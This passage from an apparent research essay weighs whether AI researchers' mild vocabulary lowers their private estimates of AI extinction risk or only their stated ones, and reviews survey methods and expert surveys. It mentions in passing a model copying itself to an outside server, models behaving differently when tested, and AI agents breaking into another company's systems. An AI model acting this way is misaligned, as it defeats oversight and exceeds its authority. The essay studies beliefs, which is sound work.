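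People with other motives could still exaggerate the risk. Talk of danger can attract staff, as Anthropic's reputation for safety helped to attract Coxon, and someone who wants to be taken seriously at a safety conference has a reason to give a risk estimate of 30% when she believes 10%. Leahy and Alfour had accused the heads of AI companies of understating their concern, admitting privately that AGI progress should stop but keeping quiet in public so that they could go on racing. The same executive could do both, exaggerating the risk to recruits and playing it down to regulators.

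Strategic presentation can therefore raise or lower a stated p(doom). If our researcher says 4% at a machine-learning workshop and 20% at a safety retreat, her private figure might be either of those or something in between. If she then leaves her safety group for a university and starts telling everyone 10%, her friends may think that her new vocabulary has lowered her estimate, when in fact she believed 10% all along and has only stopped exaggerating it to them.

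## Study designs that could tell belief change from strategic presentation

Her friends could have avoided this mistake by asking for her private estimate before and after she moved. The table shows what each explanation of mild talk predicts, assuming that answers given under a person's name reach a machine-learning audience that dislikes talk of extinction.

| Explanation | Private belief over time | Gap between private and stated belief | Anonymous p(doom)s compared with named ones | Researchers who never adopted the vocabulary |
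|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change caused by vocabulary | Falls after a researcher adopts it | Opens at first, then shrinks | Higher at first, similar later | No such fall |
| Strategic presentation | Stays the same | Opens and remains | Higher | Private belief also stays the same |
| Learning from evidence | Falls as the evidence arrives | Small | Similar | Similar fall, if they saw the same evidence |
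| Selection | Stays the same in each person, while the group's average falls | Small | Similar | Stays the same in each person |
| Reverse causation | Low before she adopts it, then stays the same | Small | Similar | Higher from the start |

Researchers who use mainstream vocabulary would sound equally mild whether their beliefs had changed or they were presenting them strategically, so their papers and talks can't settle the question. A single anonymous survey couldn't either, because a lower average p(doom) among people who use the vocabulary could result from belief change, selection or reverse causation.

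More than one explanation can also be true of the same person. If our researcher's private estimate falls from 20% to 15% because of how she talks, and she tells colleagues 5%, then her public estimate has dropped by 15 points, only five of which reflect a change in belief.

### Named and anonymous answers

The simplest test of strategic presentation is to ask researchers for their p(doom), telling a random half that their names will appear beside their answers and the other half that nobody can trace them. If the named half average 6% and the anonymous half 10%, the four-point gap estimates how much people lower their answers when they are named. It doesn't show whether researchers' private estimates have changed over time, for example by falling from 20% to 10%.

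Promising anonymity may not be enough to get honest answers. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a person distorts an answer only if all of the following hold:

- She has someone in mind whose opinion matters.
- She thinks they could learn or guess her answer.
- She thinks she knows which answer they would prefer.
- She expects a different answer to cost her something.

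Anonymity helps only if respondents believe that nobody can identify them. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for asking sensitive questions, cites a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States. In a field as small as AI safety, an employer and a job title might be enough to identify someone. The review also warns that stressing anonymity can make a question seem more sensitive.

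Respondents may also care how their answers make them look to themselves. A researcher who prides herself on being a sober engineer may not like admitting to a p(doom) of 30%, even when she is alone.

Averages can also hide distortions in opposite directions. If half the respondents work at safety organisations and overstate their p(doom) by five points, while the other half work in university departments and understate theirs by five, the named and anonymous averages will match. Researchers should therefore say exactly who will see the named answers, and compare named with anonymous answers within each group.

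Researchers could also be asked about their colleagues. Bursztyn and colleagues describe studies that asked some participants how far others "would say that they agree" with a policy, and different participants how far others "would truly agree". The answers differed little, which suggested that people weren't hiding much. The same questions would show whether AI researchers think their colleagues hide their fears. Like Coxon, though, they could be wrong about what those colleagues believe.

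All these comparisons assume that each person has one true answer. If a researcher would say 5% on Monday and 15% on Friday, she has no exact number to hide. Investigators could ask her several times over a fortnight to find out how much her answer normally varies. Otherwise they might mistake normal variation for a change of belief.

### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how many people in a group hold a sensitive belief without revealing which of them hold it. Half the participants, chosen at random, might see this list:

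- I reviewed papers for a conference this year.
- I have changed employer since 2023.
- I use an AI system to write code most days.
- I have worked in more than one country.

Half of the respondents see a list of statements and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with one more statement: "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." If people with the short list average 2.1 and people with the long list average 2.5, the extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.4, so about 40% of the group hold that belief.

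A list experiment hides each person's answer but makes the estimate much less precise. With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.1. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 20 percentage points, so with an estimate of 40%, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Asking the same 400 people directly would give a margin of about five points, if they answered honestly. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

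A list experiment is therefore worth using only if people misreport a lot. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a later note of corrections, a list experiment with 1,000 participants is likely to get closer to the truth than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. A test of strategic presentation requires a larger error, because it has to show that the direct answers are wrong. For an 80% chance of showing this with 1,000 participants, the error must exceed 16 points.

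Blair and colleagues reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that misreporting was typically below ten percentage points. Even where they expected people to overstate support for an authoritarian government, the average overstatement was about 14 points. If AI researchers hide their views less than citizens of dictatorships do, a list experiment with 1,000 researchers would probably fail to detect the misreporting.

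List experiments have also done badly when researchers could check the answers. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that compared list responses with records for each participant, one on tax evasion by Ugandan firms and one on voting. In both, direct questions were more accurate. Some participants seem to have misunderstood the task or given a reasonable-looking number without counting. AI researchers should find the counting easy, but many would recognise the technique and might wonder which statement the survey was really about. Anyone who answers "five" to the long list also reveals that she agrees with the sensitive statement.

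A list experiment measures a group and can't follow one researcher's belief, which is the bigger drawback for this question. The extra statement also has a fixed threshold. If that threshold is 10%, someone whose p(doom) falls from 40% to 15% still counts the statement as true, while someone who goes from 11% to 9% stops counting it.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Instead of hiding people's answers, a study can pay them to be accurate. Schwardmann and colleagues did this with their debaters. A debater reported a probability r, in per cent, and then won a prize with probability

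1 − (R − r/100)²

where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. The same rule works for forecasts. Suppose our researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will delay its next model. If she reports 20%, her chance of winning is 36% if the delay happens and 96% if it doesn't. Weighted by her own probabilities, that is 84%. If she reports 5%, it is 81.75%.

More generally, if she believes p and reports q, both written as fractions, her chance of winning is

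1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

She can change only the last term, so she does best by reporting what she believes. But the penalty for a small lie is tiny. Reporting 5% instead of 20% lowers her chance of winning by 2.25 percentage points, worth about $1.13 on a $50 prize. A researcher who fears for her reputation will hardly change her answer for that amount. For the same lie to cost her $100, the prize would have to be more than $4,400.

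The rule rewards people with chances of winning rather than with money, because those who dislike risk might otherwise choose a safer report. When the only outcomes are winning and not winning, everyone should prefer the higher chance of winning. Hossain and Okui proposed this in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*.

However, people don't always respond to incentives as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation* (2020) found error rates above 40% when participants had clear information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), reports that false answers leaned towards the middle of the scale. A payment meant to stop researchers understating their p(doom) could therefore lead someone who believes 5% to overstate it. Participants were most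 truthful when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of the incentives, so a study might do better to tell people only that honesty gives them the best chance of winning.

The rule fails completely for extinction, because if it happens, nobody will be left to pay or to collect. Our researcher can win only if R is 0, and her chance of winning is then 1 − q². That chance is highest when q is 0, so the rule would reward everyone for saying that extinction is impossible, whether they privately put the risk at 1% or 90%.

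### Nearer events, other forecasters and private choices

A study could instead pay for forecasts of nearer events, such as whether an AI company will report within a year that one of its models copied itself to an outside server. But such forecasts reveal little about p(doom). Suppose two researchers agree that the report has a 60% chance of appearing if AI is going to cause extinction and a 40% chance if it isn't. If their p(doom)s are 10% and 2%, they should forecast 42% and about 40%. Their eight-point difference in p(doom) would change their forecasts by less than two points, which a study could easily miss. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) names slow feedback and the lack of good stand-ins for long-run outcomes as obstacles to useful forecasts of existential risk.

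Short-run questions are better for detecting narrower changes in belief. For example, if a researcher has come to remember a worrying test log as harmless, her forecasts about similar tests should change more than her p(doom) does.

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasters with one another instead of waiting for an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and judge well, her best guess about their median is also her best guess about the truth.

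In one study, 1,284 people forecast short-run events such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. Some could win a prize for being close to what happened, some for being close to a panel of experts, and some in a draw that ignored accuracy. People rewarded for matching the experts did about as well on the main measure as people rewarded for matching the outcome, and better than those in the draw. On another measure, which used the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, people rewarded for matching the experts did slightly worse than those rewarded for matching the outcome.

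But reciprocal scoring would be a poor way to uncover a hidden p(doom). If our researcher privately believes 10% but expects the other group to say 2%, she should say 2% to win the prize. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend choosing forecasters with strong records, so that nobody expects the others to be biased, but no forecaster has a record of predicting extinction.

The method could be more useful as a check on whether researchers are learning from evidence. Suppose a panel of skilled forecasters who don't work in AI keeps its median risk estimate at 5% for six years, while robustness researchers go from 10% to 6%. Public evidence would then seem a poor explanation for the drop in the researchers' estimate, though they might have seen something inside their laboratories that the panel hadn't.

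Private choices with money at stake could show whether people act on the risk estimates they give. A study might ask a researcher how much she would need to receive in ten years to give up $100 now. She can't use the later payment if she is dead, so expecting extinction should raise the amount she asks for. If she wants 5% a year for waiting, she should ask for $163. If she also thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within the ten years, she should ask for $181. But a colleague who has no fear of extinction and wants 6% a year would ask for $179, so the study would have trouble telling fear of extinction from slightly greater impatience.

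Donations are also a poor guide to anyone's p(doom), because someone may give nothing to an AI safety charity that she thinks is badly run. Such choices could still help in a randomised experiment. If the experiment randomly assigns researchers to write for different audiences, the groups should be about equally impatient and have similar opinions of the charity, so neither factor would explain a later difference in their choices.

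### An experiment with random assignment

None of these methods can by itself show that vocabulary causes a change of belief. That requires changing the vocabulary of some researchers and not others. An experiment of this kind could go as follows:

1. Recruit researchers whose current project would honestly suit either audience, such as work on detecting when a model behaves differently in tests. At least a week before the main task, ask them privately for several forecasts, including their p(doom).
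2. Assign each of them at random to write a description of the project and record a ten-minute talk about it, either for a machine-learning workshop or for a safety audience.
3. Give nobody anything new to read, so that the evidence stays the same.
4. Ask for the same private forecasts straight afterwards and again six months later.

If the workshop talks leave out extinction but the two groups' private p(doom)s stay equal, the participants have changed only their wording. If the workshop group's private p(doom) ends up lower, their beliefs have changed too, and the answers six months later show whether the difference lasts.

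The two groups could also differ because writing for the safety audience raised people's p(doom). The experiment therefore needs a third group who describe something unrelated, such as how their team organises its code. In the replication by Vaidis and Sleegers, some students similarly wrote a neutral essay.

With a few more random assignments, the experiment could also test the mechanisms. Some of the workshop group could answer a recorded question about why extinction is unlikely, which would make them argue against their own view. If they were the only ones who changed their minds, self-persuasion would be a better explanation than self-perception. Others could be told that a listener had understood their talk perfectly, as in the saying-is-believing experiments. But each extra comparison would need more participants.

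The number of participants depends on the size of effect the experiment has to detect. For two equal groups, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.25, about the gap between opposing sides in the debating experiments, n is about 250. If p(doom)s in the field have the spread assumed earlier, an effect of that size would take someone from 10% to about 7%.

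Surveying people before the task as well as after it reduces this number. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier answers account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the later ones, so the experiment needs only 36% of 250, or 90 people per group. If a third of them are likely to ignore the survey six months later, the experiment should start with 135 per group, or 405 across all three groups.

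That might still be optimistic, because the debaters argued for opposite sides, whereas most people in the workshop group would only be leaving something out. If the workshop's effect were half as large, the experiment would need four times as many people, or 360 per group even with the earlier measurement. A small experiment that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that vocabulary has no effect.

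### When participants guess the purpose

A researcher who has just written for a safety audience may feel that reporting a p(doom) of 1% to the experimenters would look odd, so she says 5%. The experiment would record this strategic presentation as belief change, even though she still believes 1%.

Bursztyn and colleagues discuss the same problem in research on immigration. If a study tells people that immigration doesn't harm the labour market, they may express more support for immigration because they think they should. The review suggests several remedies, which the AI experiment could borrow:

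- The experimenters could present it as a study of how scientists explain technical work.
- An apparently unrelated team could run the survey six months later, so that participants don't connect it with the talk.
- Participants could have the chance to sign an anonymous petition for stricter safety rules, with the experimenters seeing only how many people in each group signed.
- At the end, participants could say which answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

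AI safety researchers might soon see through a cover story, because many of them know one another and some have read *Cached Selves*. One participant could spoil the follow-up by revealing the study's purpose in a group chat. Excluding everyone who guesses the purpose could bias the comparison, because people asked to write for a safety audience might guess it more often, and the experiment would then lose different kinds of people from each group. The study should report its results both with and without the people who guessed.

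Asking about p(doom) earlier can also hide a real change in belief. A participant who remembers answering 10% may repeat it to seem consistent, even if she now believes 7%. Schwardmann and colleagues reduced this risk by never asking a debater the same factual question twice and by mixing in questions on unrelated topics to disguise what they were studying. An AI survey could similarly ask about extinction by 2100 on one occasion and about losing control of AI on another. But answers to different questions correlate less strongly than answers to the same question asked twice. If the correlation dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, the experiment would need about 190 people per group instead of 90.

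### Following researchers for years

A six-month experiment can't show how ten years of giving talks in mainstream vocabulary would affect a researcher's private beliefs. Participants could repeat the task every month, but few researchers would let an experimenter choose their vocabulary for a decade. A panel study, which questions the same people at intervals, can cover that time because the participants choose their own words.

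A panel study should follow doctoral students from before they publish, recording their private p(doom) every six months along with what they read, whom they work with and how they describe their research. If a student's p(doom) falls before she adopts mainstream vocabulary, the vocabulary can't have caused the fall, but it might have if she adopts it first. The study should keep surveying people who leave the field, because otherwise the average p(doom) would fall when frightened researchers left, even if nobody had changed their mind.

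The study also needs students who never adopt mainstream vocabulary. Suppose the average risk estimate falls from 10% to 7% over five years among students who adopt it, and from 10% to 9% among the others. Something other than the vocabulary presumably lowered both groups' estimates by one point, leaving two points attributable to the vocabulary. This comparison also accounts for events that alarm the whole field at once, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

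The remaining two points may have a cause other than the vocabulary. The students who adopted it probably also had more sceptical colleagues and read fewer papers about catastrophe. Researchers running a panel can record such differences and adjust for them, but they will miss some.

A machine-learning fellowship with too many good applicants could fill its last places by lottery. The winners would spend years with mainstream colleagues and the losers mostly wouldn't, but the two groups would otherwise be alike at the start. Any later difference in their p(doom) estimates would combine the effects of vocabulary, colleagues and evidence. If there were no difference, vocabulary would probably have had little effect, unless something else about the fellowship had offset this by making the winners more worried.

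The panel would take years to produce a useful answer. Researchers who have already spent a decade talking about robustness can't supply a private estimate from before they began unless they wrote one down at the time, as some may have in a diary or an email. An estimate they posted on a forum would be a stated belief, which they may have chosen to suit the forum.

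## What surveys and public statements show about AI researchers' beliefs

In several surveys, AI researchers have estimated how likely a catastrophe is, and a few people have publicly described changing their minds about it. But no published survey appears to have recorded the same researchers' estimates before and after years of using mainstream vocabulary, or to have asked AI researchers whether they hide their fears at work. The evidence on both points is therefore indirect.

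### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. In recent rounds it asked for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to its *FAQ*, each person got one of three versions of the question at random: a general one, one covering only the next 100 years, or one covering only catastrophes that happen because humans can't control AI.

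In 2023, the general version of the question got a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026.

The doubling of the median may overstate how much opinion changed, because a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents in 2024 answered 10% or more. If 2% of respondents had switched from one of those answers to 5%, the median would have been below 10%. Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or less and a quarter were 25% or more.

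Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind. In 2023, one of the narrower versions of the extinction question got a median answer of 10%, while the general version got 5%, even though it covers everything in the narrower one. AI Impacts also cites an experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". People's extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts doubts that people who answer 5% often mean something so small, since they could have answered 0% or 1%, and it knows of only one experiment that found the effect. But even a much weaker wording effect could hide the small shifts in belief that a few talks might cause.

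AI Impacts wrote to researchers individually and paid them for answering, so it may know who they were. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it removed names before releasing the 2023 answers, so respondents' colleagues can't look them up. Respondents who recognised AI Impacts as part of the AI safety world might still have raised their risk estimates to suit it. In 2022 it tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and got similar response rates, but response rates don't show whether the logos affected the answers people gave.

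A survey of the whole field could easily miss a large change among safety researchers, and AI Impacts didn't report separate results for them. In 2023 it asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% said the topic was a particular interest. If all of them had lowered their p(doom) from 20% to 10%, the mean for the whole survey would have fallen by only about one percentage point, which is less than it rose the following year.

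Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. AI Impacts argues that the 5% median therefore can't be the result of worried people answering more often, which seems right. But it also means that many answers came from people who had barely considered the question, and they are unlikely to have spent years hiding a fear of superhuman machines.

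### Smaller surveys and expert panels

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reported safety researchers' answers separately. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

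All nine averages for the safety researchers are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7), so they probably come from just seven people. Most of these researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge and were presumably already worried when they applied.

Field's other results show that a general expression of concern reveals little about someone's p(doom). Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

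O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them name their concerns in their own words. Portfolio reports that only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey and so isn't a neutral critic, points out that only 4% of the people invited responded, compared with 15% in its own 2023 survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to following the same people for years. It periodically asks AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, for new forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same is true of p(doom) estimates, a researcher who moves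 from 10% to 7% may still be well within the range she originally considered plausible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's more recent results, including a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. No published analysis appears to compare panel members' p(doom) estimates with the words they use at work.

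*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also questioned the same experts repeatedly, but only over three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts rated each risk anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and revised their ratings. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures are very weak evidence of what the experts believe about extinction.

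| Survey | Anonymity | Same people more than once? | Separate results for safety researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Released data has no names | Some may have answered twice, but the results compare whole rounds | No |
| Field | Reports figures for groups | Yes, before and after a short reading | Yes, probably for seven people |
| UCL | Reported figures are totals | No | Not for the 3% figure |
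| Forecasting Research Institute | Main figures are group medians | Yes, at intervals | Not in the main figures |
| The 272-expert study | Experts rated anonymously | Yes, in three rounds | Not in the main figures |

Field and the 272-expert study both questioned participants more than once, but participants read new arguments in between. The repeated measurements are therefore a poor test of whether vocabulary changes beliefs, since any change in participants' answers could come from what they learned.

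Surveys aimed at people who work on long-term risk find more worry. In early 2021, 91% of respondents from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI gave at least a 10% chance that AI systems acting against their makers' intentions would leave the future drastically worse than it could have been. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The two questions differ too much for the results to show a trend.

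*Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, and quotes many of them by name. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said it had put people off by pushing weird or extreme views. This gives researchers a reason to use milder words, but it isn't evidence that anyone's beliefs changed. One interviewee, David Krueger, said that preference falsification "seems to run rampant in the world", but he was explaining why humanity struggles to coordinate, not accusing his colleagues of hiding how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

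### How newcomers can look like a change of mind

The number of safety researchers has grown, so their average p(doom) depends partly on who has joined. Suppose 100 researchers have an average p(doom) of 30%, and 100 newcomers with an average of 10% join them. The field's average would fall to 20% even though nobody had changed their mind.

Now suppose the original 100 drop to 24% and only 50 newcomers join, with an average of 12%. The field's average is again 20%, so surveys of the whole field before and after would show the same ten-point fall in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a surveyor would have to ask the original 100 again.

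AI Impacts' own sample has also changed in this way. In 2023 it expanded its invitations from authors at two conferences to authors at six conferences and journals. It also thinks its 2024 sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it recruits from. A worried researcher at one of these companies could therefore drop out of the survey while still working in the field and being just as worried.

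The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk shows how much self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean answer before the event to a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The wording and date also differed, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

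### Why anonymous answers sound more worried than public talk

About half of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, yet very few of the safety papers published up to November 2023 dealt explicitly with extinction. Strategic presentation could explain this difference, if researchers tell AI Impacts what they don't feel able to say at work. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many prominent researchers signed in 2023, was an attempt to make such concerns easier to express. Its introduction says that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, but doesn't give figures for how many people find it difficult.

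A similar mismatch appears among the survey answers themselves. In 2024, 83% of respondents said that AI's potential to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. The 2023 survey showed a similar pattern, which the blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found contradictory because a 10% chance of extinction would cause him extreme concern. But the questions about concern covered only the next 30 years, so someone who expects a catastrophe later could consistently answer this way. A wish to hide one's fears from colleagues doesn't explain why people give a high probability in one answer and show little concern in another, because both answers have the same audience.

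The UCL result may reflect what researchers pay attention to more than what they believe. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still mention deepfakes first because she reads about them every week.

Some researchers may also avoid the subject out of professional caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, attributes this caution to the "AI winters", periods when overpromising gave the field a bad name. Researchers learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. Someone trained that way may give AI Impacts a number when surveyed and never use it again. She would then have no firm private belief that mainstream vocabulary could soften. According to the same paper, some colleagues say, when asked, that they expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but otherwise seem to live as before.

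Even the best-known estimates can be tentative. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The gap between anonymous answers and public talk counts against the strong hypothesis that years of talking mildly about risk reliably bring private belief into line with public words. If that were true, researchers who speak mildly in public would also give mild anonymous answers. The surveys can't rule out a smaller drop in private concern, because they don't match each researcher's anonymous answers to their own papers and talks.

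The rise in the average estimate between 2023 and 2024 doesn't show whether vocabulary changed beliefs either. New AI systems could have raised everyone's estimate by four points while vocabulary lowered it by two, and the survey would show only the net rise of two points.

### People who changed their minds

Tracking individual researchers' estimates over time could show changes in belief that averages can't, but most of the public estimates from 2026 have no earlier figure from the same person for comparison. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)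 reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Nanda and Irving both appear in a series of filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers admit the group is unrepresentative. They approached people they knew, and safety staff are overrepresented. Nanda said he would leave his job if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risks. This reason for staying depends on the danger being real, so he has little to gain by convincing himself that it isn't. The same is true of a researcher who uses mild words to recruit others to safety work.

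Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, became much more worried about the risks of AI. He has said he knew the arguments about catastrophe for years but ignored them, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. In a TED talk, he said researchers had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it "might be just in a few years". In March 2026, he told Canada's House of Commons that AI systems able to escape human control were "on the horizon".

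Bengio describes a bias towards reassuring beliefs that does not depend on vocabulary. Someone who has spent decades improving AI has a motive to doubt that it is dangerous, whether he calls his subject deep learning or superintelligence. The change he describes also came with new evidence, since AI had improved faster than he expected.

Paul Christiano's statements also suggest a rise, though less clearly. In September 2026 he said there was "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Chivers writes that Christiano "now sees" this risk, which implies he didn't before. But "meaningful" could mean 2% or 20%, and the estimates he gave in 2023 weren't limited to the near term.

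*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes a change in what its author was willing to discuss. Less than a decade ago, at a gathering of futurists and academics, a stranger asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. His first thought was that she should "at least buy me a drink first". He has now written a paper about AI systems that improve themselves. His estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe may have risen, or the subject may have become respectable enough to write about.

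Falls in concern about AI risk are harder to document than rises, because people who stop worrying have less reason to announce it. One writer with a background in mathematics and computer science, who had considered a career in AI safety, later became much more sceptical and blamed misleading language for part of the earlier belief. For example, the writer said that "self-driving car" suggests a trustworthy driver with good intentions, whereas calling the same car "pre-driven" suggests a machine that follows its makers' rules and fails when they overlooked something.

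The writer began replacing terms such as "artificial intelligence" with ones such as "classification algorithms", and reported that no argument for AI risk stayed convincing afterward. This is the closest of these accounts to the hypothesis, because putting the same arguments in technical words made them less persuasive. The writer thought this was a correction, since the old terms had made present-day software sound more like a person than it was.

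Some arguments remain about as strong in mainstream vocabulary. "A swarm of AI agents attacked another company" becomes "programs that OpenAI was running broke into another company's computers", which is about as alarming. An argument that seems weaker after translation may have depended on an image of a scheming robot, or the translator may have left out part of it, as our researcher does when she turns a 10% chance of extinction into a remark about distributional shift.

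The writer gave two other reasons. One was that saving the universe is a flattering job for someone good at mathematics, which gave the writer a motive to believe that the universe needed saving. The other was that people usually state probabilities as percentages, so they may be reluctant to write a number with 30 zeros after the decimal point. The writer suspected that the chance of AI safety work being effective was below 10⁻⁵⁰, but this is a different quantity from p(doom). Without a p(doom) from before and after the change of words, we cannot tell how much of the new scepticism came from language.

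### Why people's own explanations are weak evidence

People who explain why they changed their minds about AI may misidentify the cause, because they can't compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Bengio can remember both the arguments he ignored and the progress that surprised him, but he can't observe what he would have believed if AI had improved more slowly.

His present beliefs also affect how he remembers his earlier state of mind. Before 2023 he might reasonably have put the arguments aside because superhuman AI seemed a century away. Now that he is frightened, that decision may look to him like avoidance. The writer who rejected AI risk has the opposite problem, because someone who now finds the arguments weak will naturally explain their earlier appeal by something other than their quality.

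These explanations are also beliefs stated to particular audiences. A famous scientist who says "I looked away" is making a candid admission to people who wish he had spoken sooner. A sceptic may prefer to say "the language misled me" rather than "my friends all believed it", though both explanations could be true.

Asking people why they hold a belief may not reveal what caused it. Festinger and Carlsmith paid men $1 to praise a dull task, and the men later said they had enjoyed it. If asked why, they might have sincerely mentioned the satisfying feel of the pegs. None of them could have known from his own experience that he would have found the task boring if he had been paid $20.
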